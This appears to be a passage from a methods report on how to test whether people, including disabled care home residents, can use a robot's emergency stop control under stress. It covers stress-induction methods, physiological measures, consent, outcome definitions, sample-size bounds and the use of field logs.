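*Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response* (Giles, Mahoney and colleagues, 2014) compared four tasks in the same 24 students, each on a different day: the Trier test, the socially evaluated cold pressor, difficult sums on a computer and a neutral task. The Trier test and the cold pressor had the strongest effects overall. The effects of the Trier test generally lasted at least 20 minutes afterwards, while those of the cold pressor mostly ended when students took their arm out of the water. Only the Trier test significantly raised students' reported tension.

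Virtual reality can show people a fire or flood that nobody could safely stage. *A systematic scoping review identifying effective virtual reality stress tasks* (Sikora, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 110 studies that used virtual reality to cause stress, including 33 with a virtual version of the Trier test. *Open TSST VR* (Linnig, Seel and colleagues, 2025) provides a free virtual version, so a team doesn't have to assemble a panel. But 85% of the studies in the review used healthy adults or students, so there is much less evidence on how disabled people respond.

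| Method | What it has been shown to change | Main limit in a test of a stop control |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | People notice fewer of their own errors | They hurry without being afraid |
| Noise | It impairs speech recognition by voice agents | Knibb and Morton did not compare their siren with silence |
| Second task | Pilots fighting to control an aircraft made more errors on a clicking task | It overloads people rather than frightening them |
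| Trier test | Distress, heart rate and cortisol rise | People fear being judged, not being hurt |
| Cold pressor | Cortisol rises | It occupies a hand, and the effects fade quickly |
| Virtual reality | Heart rate and skin conductance rise | It can cause motion sickness, and blind people cannot see the scene |
| Simulator | Pilots responded more slowly after an engine failure | Participants know that they are safe |
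| Surprise event | Pilots took about twice as long to respond to a stall | It works only once |

The most realistic test for the care home robot combines an unexpected fault during a second task with ordinary kitchen noise. The team could first give the Trier test to some of the staff and visitors, then stage the fault within about ten minutes of the speech. Comparing them with people who skipped the speech would show whether stress itself makes the control harder to use. It would not show how people behave when a robot has hold of their sleeve, because that may affect them differently from nervousness about an interview.

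### Checking that people were stressed

Heart rate and skin conductance (how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating) respond within seconds, so they can show whether a participant reacted to the fault. Both also change when a person moves. Some heart medicines and spinal injuries weaken these responses, so a flat reading from a disabled participant does not prove the person was calm.

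Cortisol is much slower. According to Giles and colleagues, it peaks 10 to 30 minutes after the stress ends and takes about 90 minutes to return to normal. Alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva, peaks after 5 to 10 minutes. A saliva sample can therefore show that the session was stressful, but not how stressed the person was when they pressed the stop control.

These measures often give conflicting results. In the injector trial, alpha-amylase rose after the simulated emergency but cortisol did not. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* reports that only about a quarter of Trier test studies found a significant link between cortisol and how stressed people felt. In *Assessing operator stress in collaborative robotics*, Borghi, Ruo and colleagues (2025) recorded 21 students as they learned to program a robot arm. Agreement between the students' own ratings and the individual measures of their heart,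 skin, brain and facial expressions ranged from 42% to 77%.

A sensible minimum is to record heart rate and skin conductance throughout, and to ask participants to rate their stress from 0 to 10 at the start and just after the fault. The team should use the results to judge whether the method worked for a group as a whole, not to discard participants who seem too calm, since some people are also calm in real emergencies.

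### Consent, withdrawal and medical risk

Telling participants exactly what will happen would spoil the surprise, but they still need to know what they are agreeing to. In the consent form, researchers can state that the robot may behave unexpectedly and may touch them, that the session could frighten them, and that some details will be explained only at the end. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data.

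An ethics committee let Beckers and colleagues skip individual consent because they collected no personal data and expected no harm. That reasoning would not apply to a study designed to frighten people.

Participants have the right to withdraw, but one who shouts "stop" may mean the robot or the whole experiment. The team should therefore agree on a separate signal for leaving, such as a coloured card or, for someone who cannot speak or lift an arm, a long blink. If in any doubt, the observer should end the session and accept the lost result.

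Some residents with dementia cannot give legal consent. Someone authorized to decide for them may be able to agree, but the team should still treat a resident's reluctance as a refusal. Residents may also find it hard to say no to the staff they depend on, so someone else should recruit them.

Stress researchers usually leave out the people who face the greatest medical risk. Giles and colleagues excluded students with heart disease, high blood pressure, anxiety disorders or a history of panic attacks. *Social and physiological stress elicit divergent psycho-physiological dynamics and motor cortex activation*, which used both the Trier test and cold water, excluded anyone with a major neurological, psychiatric or cardiovascular diagnosis. If a team does the same, nobody will learn whether the stop control works for these people. It can often include them with a gentler test:

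- **Trauma.** Before the session, participants see a list of broad themes, such as fire, collision or being held, and can rule out any of them. A researcher phones them the next day.
- **Epilepsy.** The test uses no flashing lights, and its timing does not disrupt sleep or medication. Someone who knows how to respond to a seizure is in the room.
- **Heart disease.** A doctor approves the plan for each person. The team does not use cold water, which raises blood pressure, and keeps a defibrillator nearby.

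For some people, any deliberate fright will be too risky. The team can still test whether these people can find and press the button when calm, but should report that it has no result for them under stress.

### What to measure

The team should write down its definitions before the first session, so that it cannot adjust them to suit the results.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hazard to press | Time from the first moment the participant could have noticed the hazard to the first press, word or gesture that should stop the machine |
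| Press to standstill | Time from that action until every dangerous part is still |
| First-attempt success | Share of people facing the hazard whose first attempt stopped the machine before the deadline |
| Wrong control | Share who used something else, such as a light switch, believing that it would stop the machine |
| False activations | Stops without a hazard, per hour of ordinary use |
| Knowledge of the stop | Share who could correctly tell, a few seconds later, whether the machine had stopped |

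A video camera that records 30 frames a second can time the first two measures to within about 0.03 seconds, during which the robot's arm moves less than a centimetre. Video is more reliable than the robot's own log, which might record the stop command but not that the arm kept moving.

The moment when someone could have noticed the hazard depends on the person. If the arm moves silently, a blind resident may not be able to notice the hazard until the arm touches her. Her hazard-to-press time would then start at the touch, but the deadline should stay the same, because the arm is just as dangerous. She may fail every time even if the button works well, which would show that the robot needs to make a sound when it moves.

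An average press time excludes people who never press, so it makes the control look better than it is. Suppose that 10 of 15 residents press after 1.5 seconds on average and five do nothing. The average looks excellent even though a third of the residents failed to stop the robot. The main result should be that 10 of 15 stopped it in time.

To find out whether participants know the robot has stopped, a researcher can ask, "What is the robot doing now?" This is better than "Did you realise it had stopped?", which gives away the answer.

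The team should report every measure separately for each group, with the number of people as well as the percentage. It should also report results under stress separately from those under calm conditions.

### Finding causes, redesigning and retesting

Umasunthar and colleagues sorted failures by the four steps of an injection: take off the caps, put the correct end against the thigh, activate the device and hold it in place. An independent allergist watched the videos, and the researchers recorded the first step each mother got wrong. At one year, a third of the mothers with one injector had failed to remove all its caps, and 17% of those with the other had used the wrong end. Two injectors with the same overall success rate could therefore need quite different redesigns.

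A team can do the same with the six steps of the stop sequence, but an early failure hides later ones. If a resident never finds the button, nobody learns whether she could have pressed it. At the end of the session, the team should therefore put her hand on the button and ask her to press it.

The FDA also recommends recording "close calls", in which someone makes a dangerous error but recovers in time. A visitor who hits the light switch and then finds the stop button has succeeded, but the next visitor may not find it in time. After the test, an interviewer should ask open, neutral questions about each error, such as "What happened there?" Some participants won't know they made an error, and others will give a different reason from the one the observer assumed.

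Defibrillator tests have traced users' errors to their causes in this way. *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004) reports a test in which 64 untrained volunteers each used one of four models. With two of the models, volunteers placed every pad on the manikin's bare skin. With the other two, they failed to do so with 50% and 44% of the pads. *Learning in a crisis moment* attributes the volunteers' errors to faults that included a missing picture of where the pads go, instructions that left out steps, and a device that users had to switch on themselves. In the study by Beckers and colleagues, three students accidentally turned the defibrillator off while trying to press the shock button. The spoken prompts had confused them, and the two controls were evidently too easy to mix up.

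Manufacturers often respond to such errors by promising clearer instructions or more training. The FDA does not accept these promises unless a new test shows that the change works. This is a sound rule for stop controls too, since a visitor will not have read the manual.

The retest needs new participants because the original ones know what to expect. It can focus on the steps that the redesign affects, but there may be more of these than it seems. For example, if a button is lowered so that wheelchair users can reach it, a table may block it for someone standing, or it may end up where a passing trolley could hit it.

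### How many people to test

Suppose that 15 people try the control and all of them stop the robot. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each person fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody in a group of n people fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

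A control that fails 18% of the time would therefore get through this test without a failure one time in 20, and one that fails 10% of the time would do so about one time in five.

To bring the bound below a chosen limit L, the team needs at least this many people, with no failures:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − L)

| People tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
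| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If no one fails, the team can roughly estimate the upper bound on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of people tested. One failure among 15 people raises the bound to about 28%. Getting it below 5% takes 93 people if one fails, instead of 59 if none do.

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants is meant for finding common flaws, and a test that small can't show that failures are rare. The guidance cites a study in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random samples of 15 of them found at least 90% of its known problems, and 97% on average. A flaw that affects one user in four has a 99% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, but one that affects one user in 50 has only a 26% chance.

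The FDA will not accept a numerical target as proof of safety. Slides from the US National Academies give an example of such a target: 90% of first-time users can program a drug pump within five minutes. Manufacturers had claimed to beat such targets without explaining the remaining failures. A team testing a stop control should publish the failure rate and its upper bound, and explain every failure.

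Combining the groups does not lower the bound for any one of them. If each of the five care home groups has 15 people and nobody fails, the bound for all 75 people is about 4%, but the bound for residents with weak hands is still 18% because only 15 of them took part. Repeated trials don't help much either. If 15 people each stop the robot four times, the team has 60 results, but they come from only 15 people, each of whom was surprised only once.

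Testing 299 people in every group would take almost 1,500 participants, which few companies could afford. A realistic plan is to start with 15 per group, fix the flaws, and then test at least 59 new people from the groups most likely to fail. A machine can press the button thousands of times to measure the hardware's reliability, so the human trials can focus on whether people can use the control under stress.

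The bound also applies only to the test conditions. If real danger frightens people more than the foam-covered arm did, the true failure rate may be higher than the bound, no matter how many people took part.

### When a group is too small

Some groups will never reach 15 participants. A team might find only four residents in the region who control a robot with a sip-and-puff tube. Even if all four stop the robot, the upper bound on the failure rate is 53%, so the team can predict very little about whether the next such user will succeed. Merging the four with wheelchair users who can press a button would lower that bound, but the combined figure would not show how well the stop control works for sip-and-puff users.

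Studying each resident closely is more useful. Over several weeks, the team can measure how long each person takes to operate the tube, how often it fails and what happens when they are tired. If one resident makes 59 calm attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that resident under those conditions is just under 5%, assuming that one attempt does not affect the next. These measurements can reveal a control that would be hopeless in an emergency, but they do not replace a surprise test.

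Companies that make similar machines could also pool their results, if they agree on scenarios and definitions. Disability organisations may be able to recruit participants nationwide, and researchers can visit those who find travelling hard.

The robot's design has to compensate when few people with a particular disability have tested the stop control. The robot can move more slowly near these users, stop by itself if it touches them, and let a second person stop it. The manufacturer can test the control with each new user at home before the robot starts work, and again if their condition changes. It should also state in the manual how many people with that disability took part in the tests, so buyers can judge the risk.

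### What field logs and complaints add or hide

Once the robot is on sale, the team can learn from real emergencies that an ethics committee would not let them stage. The robot should log every press, including half-presses, repeated presses and touches just outside a screen button, and how long it took to stop. The team can use these records to find worn brakes, a button that people often hit by accident, or a home where nobody has pressed the button for a year.

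Logs are much worse at revealing missed activations, because someone who cannot find the button leaves no record. Suppose a log shows that 200 people tried to stop the robot in an emergency and 197 succeeded, a success rate of 98.5%. If another 100 people needed to stop it but never managed to press anything, the true rate is 197 out of 300, or about 66%.

The company therefore has to look for emergencies in which nobody pressed the stop control. The robot can flag any moment when its arm meets unexpected resistance, someone pushes it away, or someone unplugs it while it is moving. A person should then find out whether the user wanted to stop the robot and couldn't. The records that the EU requires for driverless vehicles leave out even the stop requests that passengers make.

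Complaints can include details that a log cannot record, such as that the button was behind a curtain. But someone with dementia may not remember the incident, and someone who cannot use an app's stop button may not be able to use its complaint form either. Staff may solve a problem by taping over the button and never report it. The FDA warns that users' accounts of how they use a device at home can be incomplete or inaccurate, and recommends also observing them where practical.

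Fewer complaints may be a bad sign if the people who had trouble have stopped using the robot. The company should phone a random sample of current and former users and ask whether they ever wanted to stop the robot and could not. To compare groups, it needs to know which users have which impairments. It should explain why it is asking, make answering voluntary, and store the answers separately from users' accounts. It also needs the hours of use in each group, because ten failures in 1,000 hours are far worse than ten in 100,000.

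A short monthly drill could also test whether each user can stop the robot during an ordinary task. Users expect the drill, so it measures their ability at its best, but it can show before an emergency that someone with a progressive illness is losing the strength to press the control.

When a company redesigns a control after an accident, it can follow the FDA's advice on recalls. Researchers put the new design through the same kind of test as the old one. They then show participants both versions and ask whether the change would prevent the original error and whether it could cause a new one.
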